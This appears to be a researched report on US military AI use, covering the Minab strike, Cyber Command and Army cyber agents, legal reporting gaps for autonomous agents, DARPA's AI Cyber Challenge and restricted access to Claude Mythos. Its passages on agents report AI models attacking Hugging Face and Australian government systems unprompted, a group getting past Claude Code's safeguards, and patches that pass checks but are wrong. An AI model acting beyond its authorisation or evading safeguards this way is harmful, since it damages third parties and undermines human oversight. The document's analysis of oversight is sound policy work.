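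The two accounts are more compatible than their headlines suggest. People probably put the site on the list by mistake. The AI failure that officials described to Bloomberg was that the software did not catch the mistake. Headlines saying that the Pentagon "blames AI" overstate this, because the department has published no conclusion and the officials also blamed old data and staff cuts.

### What the companies say, and what is still unknown

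Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added features to Maven that "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". This shows that Palantir could build the check that some Central Command staff thought they already had, though it does not prove that the company had broken its contract.

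The contract should have settled who was responsible for that check. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that AI tools lack features to prevent such harm because militaries seldom request them. If the department did not order the feature, Palantir can reasonably say it delivered what the customer bought. But a company that sells faster target vetting should expect its users to drop some of their own checks. By November, Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales message, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

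According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on a strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one. His statement is consistent with the company's evidence in court that it could not see the department's prompts.

The language model in Maven that day was almost certainly Claude. It was the only frontier model on the department's classified networks, and two people familiar with the technology told Metz that the military was using it in the war. Some outlets go further. The Decoder, for example, reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. That number closely matches the total that US forces struck with Maven's help, and The Decoder may be attributing the whole system's work to the language model. Analyses cited in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* suggest that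 a chatbot was not decisive in choosing targets.

The claim that Grok helped direct the opening strikes is weaker still. Stanley's declaration, as quoted in Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, says that Maven enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and separately praises the efficiency Grok made possible. Grok may have supported later strikes, but it had not reached the classified networks when the war began.

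Nobody has shown publicly that any language model processed the file on the Minab compound. If Claude did summarise it, the summary may have repeated the outdated label or left out a warning in the underlying documents. Maven's records might show whether an officer asked for a summary, what it contained and how long the officer spent on the target. When reporters asked in March whether AI had a role, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

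## Cyber Command and Army Cyber Command: AI for attack and defence

US Cyber Command spends far less on AI than the department wants to spend on Maven, but its requests are growing faster. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* reports that the command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" budget line in fiscal 2026, its first dedicated AI funding, and $138 million for fiscal 2027. Army Cyber Command is building and buying AI agents, some to defend Army networks and some to attack foreign ones.

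One reason is a shortage of capacity. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that it gets far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto, 2026). Another is that adversaries already use agents. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* notes that Anthropic concluded in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had got past the safeguards on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The White House's March 2026 cyber strategy promised to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both network defence and disruption.

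### What $138 million would buy

The fiscal 2027 request covers four kinds of work:

- intelligence and reconnaissance: software that gets through large datasets faster and tracks what adversaries are doing, for both attack and defence;
- attack: help with developing targets and planning missions, so that the command can offer more options and act on them sooner;
- defence: faster analysis of malicious software and intelligence, and standardised reports;
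- shared foundations: checking that AI tools work as intended, training models and staff, and running generative and agentic systems in operations.

The command would use some of the money to set up AI task forces across its organisation, like the one its Cyber National Mission Force has had since 2024, and some to give staff access to large language models at several classification levels.

The command expects its funding needs to fall to $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. That would make sense if it builds the systems first and the money to run them then comes from other budgets. The decline is harder to reconcile with agents that work around the clock, because AI companies usually charge by use.

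Congress has funded the programme's first year. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), delivered to a Senate committee in April, Rudd, who leads both Cyber Command and the NSA, called this a "significant and strategic investment" but gave no figure. He said many of the command's AI pilot projects were already affecting operations. The command can move faster than most military buyers because Congress has given it purchasing powers of its own and control over nearly $4 billion of the defence budget.

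The $138 million was still only a request in August 2026. By then, three of the four House and Senate committees that handle the defence budget had marked up the budget, according to *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends a total of about $1.07 trillion, almost exactly what the president requested. The AI line is only about 0.01 per cent of that total, so the close match does not show what will happen to it.

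### OpenAI and Twenty

Cyber Command's $3.5 million contract with OpenAI is for "AI platform training". This most likely means teaching staff to use OpenAI's products, although it could also cover adapting a model. Poulson describes the contract as OpenAI's largest public payout from the federal government, but found only one earlier discussion of it that seemed to be written by a person, a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis firm. Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board. OpenAI did not answer when Poulson asked whether it had taken steps to manage a possible conflict of interest. Nothing public shows that Nakasone influenced the award.

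The command's best-known contract for offensive AI is with Twenty, a start-up in Arlington, Virginia, founded by former military hackers and cybersecurity professionals. In the summer of 2025 Twenty signed contracts worth up to $12.6 million, which Forbes first reported that November. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Hackers Go on Offense With Help From Cyber Startup* (2025) describes the company's aim as helping military hackers automate and speed up their work against foreign networks. Twenty also won a $240,000 research contract from the Navy and has backing from In-Q-Tel, according to *The Pentagon is spending millions of dollars on AI Hackers* (Griffin, 2026). In-Q-Tel is a nonprofit that invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

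Twenty's chief executive, Joseph Lin, told Axios that the company exists to "industrialize cyber warfare" (*Cyber warfare startup Twenty is now worth $1 billion*, 2026). By June 2026 it had raised $138 million, about 11 times the maximum value of its known Cyber Command work. A month later it announced in *America's First VC-Backed Cyber Warfare Startup Raises Additional $30M from Khosla Ventures* (Twenty, 2026) that it had raised another $30 million at a valuation of $1.2 billion. Investors may expect future sales or know of other contracts. Lin said only that the company works for the military and the intelligence agencies.

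Twenty has not disclosed which AI technology its software uses. SiliconANGLE (2026) reasons that Twenty has raised too little money to build its own frontier model, so it probably uses another company's. In that case Twenty is an integrator like Palantir, and the public cannot tell whose usage policy, if any, applies to its offensive work. Since Anthropic was designated a supply chain risk, Twenty cannot use Claude for any Pentagon work.

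### Switching models, including foreign ones

Cyber Command was designing systems that would let it replace any AI model, while the rest of the department was working out how to replace Claude. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the command's first chief AI officer, told Axios in spring 2026 that it needed infrastructure that could run whatever its operators wanted, even "an open-source made-in-China model" (*How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*).

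In a system of this kind, operators' tools connect to a shared software layer, which passes each request to a model and returns the answer. Engineers can switch models by changing the model's connection to that layer, without changing the tools. The command can also compare several models on the same task.

One reason for the American military to choose a Chinese model is that many of the best models with downloadable weights are Chinese. Once the command has the weights, it can run the model on its own computers, out of the developer's reach. It would still have to worry about behaviour the developer had hidden in the model, a concern the government said it had about Anthropic. Civilian agencies have less freedom to use Chinese models. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered them to remove products from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Bot Mutiny.

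Easy switching between models also makes it harder to keep up with the retesting each new one needs. If operators can change models in an afternoon, testers and lawyers need to know which changes require a new review.

### Project Griffin: agents that defend Army networks

Project Griffin came out of a war game in April 2026, in which the Army asked technology executives to work through an imaginary crisis in the Indo-Pacific with continuous cyberattacks on the military. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) lists 12 of the companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says two more asked not to be named. AFCEA, a military communications association, reports that the Army drew about 20 possible projects from the exercise and narrowed them to three, including Griffin.

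The Army's sensors produce more data than its analysts can follow. Under Griffin, agents would read that data, decide which events are attacks and respond through security tools the Army already uses, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus software. They would have seven kinds of response to begin with, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to repairing flaws. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) sets out the main safety requirements:

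- the system must tell real threats from false alarms;
- it must keep a complete record of every action;
- administrators must be able to set, change and audit "confidence thresholds" that determine how strongly it may respond;
- a "master kill switch" must stop pending autonomous actions at the higher levels within seconds;
- an "undo" function must reverse the agents' commands.

False alarms are a problem because almost all network activity is harmless. A network might have a million events a day, ten of them attacks. An agent that caught all ten but wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless events would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, or 100 for every real attack. If it responded automatically to each false alarm, it could disrupt the Army's work more than the attacks did.

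The thresholds are meant to limit that damage. The Army might let an agent block a suspicious connection for ten minutes at 70% confidence, but require 95% confidence or a person's approval before it cuts off a headquarters. This works only if the agent's confidence is accurate, so that about 95 of every 100 alerts it rates at 95% are real. The kill switch and the undo function help only after someone notices a mistake. Undoing a firewall block restores the connection, but a unit may already have spent an hour unable to send messages.

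Officials also worry about cost. Vendors commonly charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes, so an agent that constantly monitors a large network can be expensive to run. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, warned companies against offering a cheap pilot followed by "an inflated cost at the end".

Sok's other worry was that the agents would give attackers more targets. An agent that can change firewall settings needs permission to do so, and anyone who took control of it would have the same permission. Sok described a recent incident as a "reality check" after an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face unprompted. He suggested that if an agent can do that by accident, the Army should expect worse from people who mean harm.

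Companies had until August 27, about a week after the solicitation became public, to send short proposals. More than 100 did, and the Army narrowed them to ten and then two. In late October it named Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an integrator, as the winners. *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026) puts the combined value of the pilot at $2.6 million. World Wide Technology is working with another company, Crogl, to connect the agents to the Army's tools and data. The announcement does not name the AI model that the system will use to identify attacks.

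Amazon had taken part in the exercise that led to the project. Agencies often consult industry before they write requirements, so Amazon's participation does not show that the Army favoured it. But the companies that took part learned what the Army wanted months before everyone else, which gave them an advantage when proposals were due within a week. If the Army used prototype agreements, the payments fall below the $5 million threshold at which GAO gains the right to examine the companies' records.

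### The Army's own agents

Army Cyber Command also builds agents itself. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten soldiers and civilians, to create agents that do particular jobs in a cyber unit, such as data engineer or host analyst (someone who checks individual computers for signs of intrusion). By August the command had 17 agent-based teams searching the department's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'*. The task force has since "mapped out" an all-agent version of a Cyber Protection Team, a normally human unit that finds and removes intruders.

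The task force trains the agents and has them practise in a sandbox, a closed copy of a network. People then check the agents' work and retrain them before letting them into the Army's part of the real network. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, says that the command treats each agent like a human operator with limited permissions, and that none has strayed. He also told an October conference that the command would "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time", as DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports.

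Giving an agent more freedom as it proves itself is sensible, and the Army treats new soldiers the same way. But a clean record over a few months, in narrow jobs where people check the results, is weak evidence of how agents will behave with fewer checks. A soldier who has learned a job can usually apply the same judgement to a slightly different one, whereas an agent may handle a hundred familiar cases well and fail badly on one that looks only a little different.

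Eubank said the command had "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models for this work, partly because of token costs and partly to show that it could manage without the largest companies. The choice also prevents those vendors' usage policies from restricting the work. It may weaken performance on hard cases, though the Army has published no comparison. The Army article *Speed as a Weapon* (Garrett, 2026) describes another AI tool, which lets analysts question network data in ordinary language. It quotes an officer who says the tool "empowers one analyst to act as many", but gives no measurements.

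The command's roadmap, begun in 2023, projected semi-autonomous agents by 2033, according to the U.S. Army's *Forging the Future*. In documents for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, Army Cyber Command now asks for much more autonomous agents that can find and "neutralize" targets in computer networks. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) quotes a document for vendors that calls the programme "primarily focused" on offensive missions. A public web page for the programme says the tool must "operate with minimal human oversight" (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*).

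Companies submitted 65 papers on how they would do this, and five companies presented their ideas. On October 8 officials chose one company, which they have not named. According to slides from June, the prototype was due around November 23, about six months after the start of work. No contract had been signed by mid-October, so at the same pace the prototype would be ready in spring 2027.

### Who approves an operation and what Congress hears

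Three sections of title 10 of the US Code govern military cyber operations. Section 394 gives the secretary of defence authority to conduct them "when appropriately authorized", including in secret and in places where the United States is not fighting. It does not specify who must approve a particular operation, except that secret ones need authorisation from the president or the secretary. It also classes secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", so they are not legally covert action, which requires a written presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees.

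In exchange, Congress requires reports to its defence committees. The deadlines below come from the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* and *Title 10—Armed Forces*, as published in August 2025.

| Section | What it covers | What the committees get | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 394 | All military cyber operations, including secret ones | A briefing | Every quarter |
| 395 | "Sensitive" operations, whether offensive or defensive | Written notice | Within 48 hours after the operation |
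| 396, legal reviews | Cyber capabilities intended as weapons | The combined results of reviews under international law | Every quarter |
| 396, use | Use as a weapon of a capability that a military department has approved | Written notice | Within 48 hours after the use |

Sections 395 and 396 exempt covert action and any training exercise that every affected country has agreed to. Neither section requires the department to tell Congress before it acts.

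An operation is "sensitive" under section 395 if it meets three conditions. The armed forces must carry it out. They must intend it to have a cyber effect on a foreign terrorist organisation, or on a country with which the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities. It must also carry at least a medium risk of harm to bystanders, loss of intelligence, political retaliation or unwanted detection. An operation also qualifies if it causes medium or high collateral effects, whatever the planners expected, or if the secretary decides that it should qualify.

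Because of the second condition, the 48-hour notice requirement in section 395 stops applying to operations against a country once the United States openly goes to war with it. Section 396 and the quarterly briefings still apply. The rules are less clear for the period just before a war. Ali (2019) argues in *The Bloody Nose* that section 395 does not change the oversight of some operations that prepare the ground for a conventional attack. Poulson reports that Cyber Command did this kind of preparation before the Iran war by attacking Iranian communications.

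### Testing the rules on one agent

An Army unit might buy an AI agent to disable a server that a foreign spy agency uses to direct break-ins at American companies. The United States is not at war with that agency's country. An officer would give the agent a target, a list of systems it must leave alone and a week to finish, and the agent would choose its own steps.

If the Army intends the agent as a weapon, lawyers would first have to review it. They would have to judge a range of possible behaviour, some of it never observed, whereas with most weapons they can assess what happens when someone fires them. The agent's behaviour could change if the unit later connected it to a different model, but section 396 does not specify when a modified capability needs a new review. If the Army bought the agent for reconnaissance and only later used it to disable something, there might be no weapons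 review to report. Even when there is a review, the committees get only combined results, so they might learn how many capabilities passed but not that one of them chooses its own steps.

Next, planners would estimate the risk to bystanders, which depends on the agent's route. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) quotes Hyrum Anderson, who runs the AI security firm Abundant, on this risk: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He asked what would happen if an agent passed through an American water utility that the adversary was also using and took the utility down.

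Suppose the planners think there is a 98% chance that the agent harms no bystanders and a 2% chance that it shuts down a hospital. If the department judges the risk by the most likely outcome, the risk is low. If the other risks are low too, the law doesn't require the department to notify the committees before any damage occurs, or at all if there is none. If the department judges the risk by the worst plausible outcome, the risk is high and it must notify the committees of the operation. Section 395 lets the department choose which method to use.

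It may also be unclear when the 48-hour deadlines start. If the agent disables a backup server on day three and the main server on day six, and finishes on day seven, the department could treat each disabled server as a separate use of a weapon and tell the committees about the first by day five. It could also treat the whole week as one use and report it by day nine. If an agent stayed for months to stop the server from coming back, the department might have no obvious end date to count from.

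The wording of section 396 leaves another gap. The 48-hour notice covers a capability that a military department has approved as a weapon. If the agent wrote a new program during the mission and used it to disable the server, no lawyer would have reviewed that program. The department could treat the agent and anything it writes as the approved weapon, in which case it must report the use. But a lawyer could argue that the new program is a separate capability, and that section 396 does not require notice because nobody had approved it. Congress is very unlikely to have intended to exempt unreviewed weapons from notice.

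If the agent did shut down a hospital, section 395 would probably apply even though the planners had rated the risk as low, because it also covers actual harm. This is the law's best protection against an unpredictable agent, but it works only if the Army finds out about the harm. The Army may have few chances to do so if the agent operates with minimal oversight.

A Griffin agent blocking connections on the Army's own network would fall outside both 48-hour rules, because it is neither a weapon nor meant to affect a foreign country. That is reasonable for a ten-minute firewall block, but it also means Congress would not automatically be told if a defensive agent cut off a headquarters by mistake.

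The department could close most of these gaps without new legislation. Both notice laws require the secretary to write procedures for complying with them and to inform the committees of any change at least 14 days before adopting it. Those procedures could require a new legal review whenever a unit changes the model, set the 48-hour deadline to run from the first damaging effect, and define anything an agent writes as part of the approved weapon.

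### Are the existing rules enough?

Novotny thinks existing rules are enough. Asked about the risk to civilian systems, he told Axios that the command knows "about hospitals, schools and so on" before it trains a model, and then checks that the model does what it should. He is right that the law of war protects a hospital whether a person or an AI agent attacks it, and AI-specific rules would not make the attack any more illegal.

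But his answer depends on the command knowing where the hospitals are and on its tests predicting how agents behave. The strike on the school in Minab showed how an outdated record can undermine that knowledge, and recent accidents cast doubt on the tests. Bot Mutiny, summarising Biddle's report, lists incidents in which AI agents broke into Australian government computers and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack anything. The companies that built those agents know them better than any military buyer could, and their tests did not prevent the break-ins. The department seems to have little capacity to do better, since its AI office told GAO that it had filled only three of the ten posts on its responsible AI team, according to Bot Mutiny.

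Officials also say that people stay in charge. Novotny said Cyber Command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", and Eubank said in August that "humans are all responsible for risk". The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, has been less definite. He said Griffin's agents would respond with a human operator or "perhaps in the future, even autonomously", and acknowledged that autonomous agents raise legal and policy questions.

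These statements don't strictly contradict the Army's request for an offensive tool with minimal oversight. In the imaginary operation, an officer chose the target, set the limits and ordered the launch, so officials could truthfully say that a human was in the loop. But no one approved the agent's individual steps, and any harm to a bystander would come from those steps. A more useful assurance would specify which decisions need a person's approval, such as entering a system not on the approved list or disabling anything, and what the agent must do if it cannot reach that person.

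Such a rule has a real military drawback, because an agent that has to wait for permission may miss its chance to act, and on a network cut off from the outside it may have no way to ask. The case for letting an agent act alone is strong for defence, especially when the agent can undo its actions, because attacks can unfold faster than a person can read an alert. It is much weaker for attack, because the military usually chooses when to begin and the damage may be in someone else's hospital, where no undo function can reverse it. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about how it would keep ECHOTRIBBLE from causing unintended damage.

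## Buying research: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge and the national laboratories

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) often pays for knowledge instead of a product. From 2023 to 2025 it ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a prize competition for systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and hospitals and utilities depend heavily on code that volunteers maintain. The teams had to release their systems to the public, so outsiders can examine this purchase far more closely than the $200 million agreements or the Army's agents.

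### How the competition worked

Forty-two teams entered, and a semifinal in August 2024 reduced them to seven. The prizes totalled $29.5 million. DARPA (2024) required teams to agree to release their systems as a condition of accepting prizes or competing in the final. The top three finalists won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave technical support, and each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, or $50,000 per team.

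Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*. Several of them competed, and others work for Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped with the contest, but they had access to the organisers' database and all seven teams' code. The systems ran by themselves for about 143 hours on real projects such as the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most of them written by hand so that no AI model could have seen them in training. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on models. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, reports that the systems had no internet access during the rounds apart from approved AI models and the resources needed to build them.

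Most systems combined fuzzing with language models to find flaws. Fuzzing, an older technique, feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something crashes. Language models can read the code, pick out suspicious places and write inputs designed to reach them. Once a system had an input that triggered a flaw, a model wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the software, reran the input and usually ran the project's own tests. If anything failed, the model tried again.

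The scoring reflected how much of a developer's time each submission would save or waste.

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| Proof: an input that triggers the flaw | 1 to 2 |
| Patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the software working | 3 to 6 |
| Verdict on whether an automated security warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle linking the submissions about one flaw | -7 to 7 |

Proofs, patches and verdicts lost up to half their value as the deadline approached. Teams also lost points for inaccuracy, and the penalty steepened as accuracy fell. A team with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost 6% of its score on that challenge, and one with 40% lost 13%. Theori, a security company, would have come second without these penalties.

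### The results of August 2025

Between them, the teams in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal, they had found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws and later corrected this to 63. Its corrected page still describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found, but that figure is a share of all 63, and the teams patched 80% of the flaws they found.

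These totals combine seven systems, so they overstate what a buyer would get from any one of them. Team Atlanta, led by Georgia Tech, won largely because its system kept running. It scored 392.8 points to 219.4 for the security firm Trail of Bits. Zhang and colleagues think a Wireshark challenge that needed about a terabyte of disk space probably disabled the second- and third-placed systems. In another team's system, the computer that assigned work ran out of memory and never recovered.

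Some patches passed the automatic checks but were still wrong. Zhang and colleagues put the error rate at 16% to 21% even for teams with high accuracy. They also tested two simpler patching agents on the same flaws, and experts rejected 38% to 46% of the patches that had passed. One rejected patch stopped an image library from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.

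The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with patches for 12. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers reproduced 27 issues, but some turned out not to be security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, tell users to expect errors when it processes a file, so they do not treat such errors as flaws.

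DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, verdict or bundle, so one flaw could count several times. It reports total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 on models. At $152 each, the total would cover about 2,360 tasks, which is implausibly many for seven teams and 63 flaws unless DARPA counted duplicates. The model spending alone would cover about 540, a much more likely number, so the $152 may exclude cloud computing. Dividing total spending by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw. That could still be cheap for a serious flaw, but it excludes the prize money and two years of development.

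### How current systems compare

Off-the-shelf coding agents have caught up with the contest systems at patching. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested ten combinations of commercial agents and models on the 63 planted flaws. The best correctly patched about 45, slightly more than all seven finalists managed together, but the agents had an easier job because the researchers gave them an input that triggered each flaw. A 2025 version of Claude Code patched 33. About 20% of the best agent's patches were wrong despite passing every automatic check.

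Progress at finding flaws is harder to measure on the same test. *FuzzingBrain V2* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a finalist's new system found 36 of the 40 planted flaws in software written in C. But its predecessor had already competed on those flaws, which may have helped the designers.

A harder test gave lower scores for patching. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 agents, including the contest's top three, on 213 flaws whose cause lies away from the point where the program crashes. The researchers altered the code so that agents could not repeat memorised patches. The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of cases, but solved only about half of the tasks once the researchers also tried related attacks and checked that the software still behaved normally. Sixty-seven of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

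Newer models have appeared since those tests. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find and patch flaws, according to *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026). A month later, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026). A model's skill at breaking into systems does not show how many of its patches would be right, so people still need to review them.

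### What became of the tools

All seven teams released their systems, and in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) an official said that people could "just go download and start using this". But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined all seven in *OSS-CRS* and called them "largely unusable outside their original teams". The teams had built them for the contest's cloud, which the organisers shut down afterwards. The winning system needed more than 20 virtual machines.

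Chin and colleagues, who come mostly from Team Atlanta, had a reason to stress the problem because they were introducing a framework to solve it. Their comparison lists four systems that had since gained a standalone version or instructions for running them locally, and Trail of Bits had released a version for laptops. But Chin and colleagues' main point holds, because the scoring rewarded performance during one week in August and gave teams no reason to make their software easy for outsiders to run. Andrew Chin also blamed a lack of long-term maintenance, according to Georgia Tech (2026). Maintenance still needs funding after a prize has required teams to publish their code.

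The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, has taken on part of that job. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the foundation adopted the new framework in April 2026. It now also hosts FuzzingBrain, another finalist's system, which has since found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. The foundation also has people check reports before they reach maintainers, who already receive too many bad ones. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their reward programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed them.

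DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, also offered $1.4 million in bonuses for using the systems on important real software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw. Operators of critical infrastructure have been slower to take part. Theori had agreements with fewer than five of them, and a researcher there said some wanted help but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with the health department on medical devices, but had to build a new system because the devices' software usually comes without readable source code.

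### Prizes, research contracts and laboratory agreements

A research award can follow a prize, as it did for Theori. In September 2026 DARPA chose Xint, Theori's AI security business, to study messaging apps used across the Defense Department, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026). The work covers both public apps and the department's own. As part of its proposal, Xint scanned the encrypted messaging app Signal for an hour and found three flaws that crashed the Android version. Signal's developers patched them. The company's announcement omits the price, who will own the results and whether Xint may publish them.

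The nuclear weapons laboratories have a different arrangement, in which government scientists use a company's finished model. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories* describes an agreement to work with Microsoft to put one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which researchers at the Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network and announced in August 2025 that it was running OpenAI's o3 (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Venado serves the laboratories of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA (2025) gave the purpose as national security research.

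The table compares the three arrangements. The research column describes common terms, which vary between contracts. The laboratory column is based partly on ordinary practice because the full agreement is not public.

| | Prize: AI Cyber Challenge | Typical defence research contract | Laboratory agreement: OpenAI at Los Alamos |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government pays for | The best results under published rules | Agreed work, even if the idea fails | Use of an existing model |
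| Who owns the results | The teams, but anyone may use the released code | Usually the contractor, with broad government rights to use what it funded | OpenAI presumably keeps the model; the laboratory's contract with the Energy Department governs its research |
| Who may publish | The teams and anyone who studies the code; DARPA controls the release of some contest data | The contractor, often with the agency's approval; basic research usually has more freedom | Laboratory staff, after checks for classified information |
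| Security review | Organisers verified results from an isolated contest network | Depends on the data; classified work requires clearances | Approval of the classified system, and cleared users |

Publishing the contest systems allowed researchers to find their weaknesses, including incorrect patches and dependence on a cloud that no longer existed, but it also gave up control over who uses them. A former Homeland Security official told Cybersecurity Dive that such tools could help attackers as well as defenders. DARPA accepted that risk to get the tools to the many defenders who could never afford to build their own.

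Secrecy protects weapons research at Los Alamos, but it makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the model helps scientists or how often its errors mislead them. OpenAI may not be able to judge this either, unless its agreement lets employees with security clearances see how the laboratories use the model. Los Alamos runs the model on its own supercomputer, whereas OpenAI's later agreement with the Defense Department relies on safeguards that the company runs in the cloud.

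### The $4.2 billion request for government-owned infrastructure

The Defense Department has proposed buying much more computing capacity of its own. Its fiscal 2027 budget requests $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", about 140 times the AI Cyber Challenge's prize fund. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* interprets this as government-owned data centres, chips and secure networks. The budget document does not divide the sum into projects or name the agency that would spend it.

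The programme had no funding in fiscal 2025 or 2026. The $4.2 billion depends entirely on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget legislation that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. The department did not ask for any of it through the annual defence spending bill. There is no public sign that Congress has approved the money.

Owning the hardware would make the department less dependent on cloud companies and let it decide which work gets computing power first, but it would not give the department a frontier model. Los Alamos runs its own supercomputer and still relies on OpenAI for the model.

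## Claude Mythos and the NSA: access to a restricted cyber model

The teams in DARPA's contest had to release their systems to everyone, but in April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. The model can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic wanted the organisations to be able to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. One of these organisations was the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department. The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk a month earlier.

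### Who received access

Anthropic privately chose the members of its access programme, Project Glasswing, and named only 12 of them. At launch, it was briefing the Commerce Department and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and advises hospitals, banks and utilities. An Anthropic official would not tell Axios whether the company had briefed the Pentagon (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

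On April 19, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was already using the model. One source said other parts of the Defense Department were using it too. Two days later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA did not have the model.

| Agency | Main job | Earliest reported access | Reported use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Foreign signals intelligence; protecting national security systems | By April 19 | Looking for flaws in Microsoft software; mock attacks on the government's own networks; possibly offensive operations |
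| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Testing AI models | By April 21 | Evaluating Mythos itself |
| CISA | Protecting civilian agencies and critical infrastructure | About June 10 | Scanning government code |
| UK AI Security Institute | Testing AI models | By April 19 | Testing; the NSA's British counterparts have access through it |

The NSA compared Mythos with its other tools for finding flaws in Microsoft's products and was impressed by the model's speed, according to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*. At CISA, a team that stages practice attacks on other agencies has used Mythos to find a "large number" of flaws in government software, an anonymous source told CPO Magazine.

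OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor despite the restrictions. It describes no resulting harm. But each organisation on an access list has staff and suppliers through whom others might also gain access, and Glasswing grew to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

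### Why the NSA was ahead of CISA

Neither Anthropic nor CISA would comment on the gap when Axios asked in April, and Axios' sources did not know the reason for it. CISA may have been too weak to push for access. It had lost about a third of its staff since the start of 2025, and the president's budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like".

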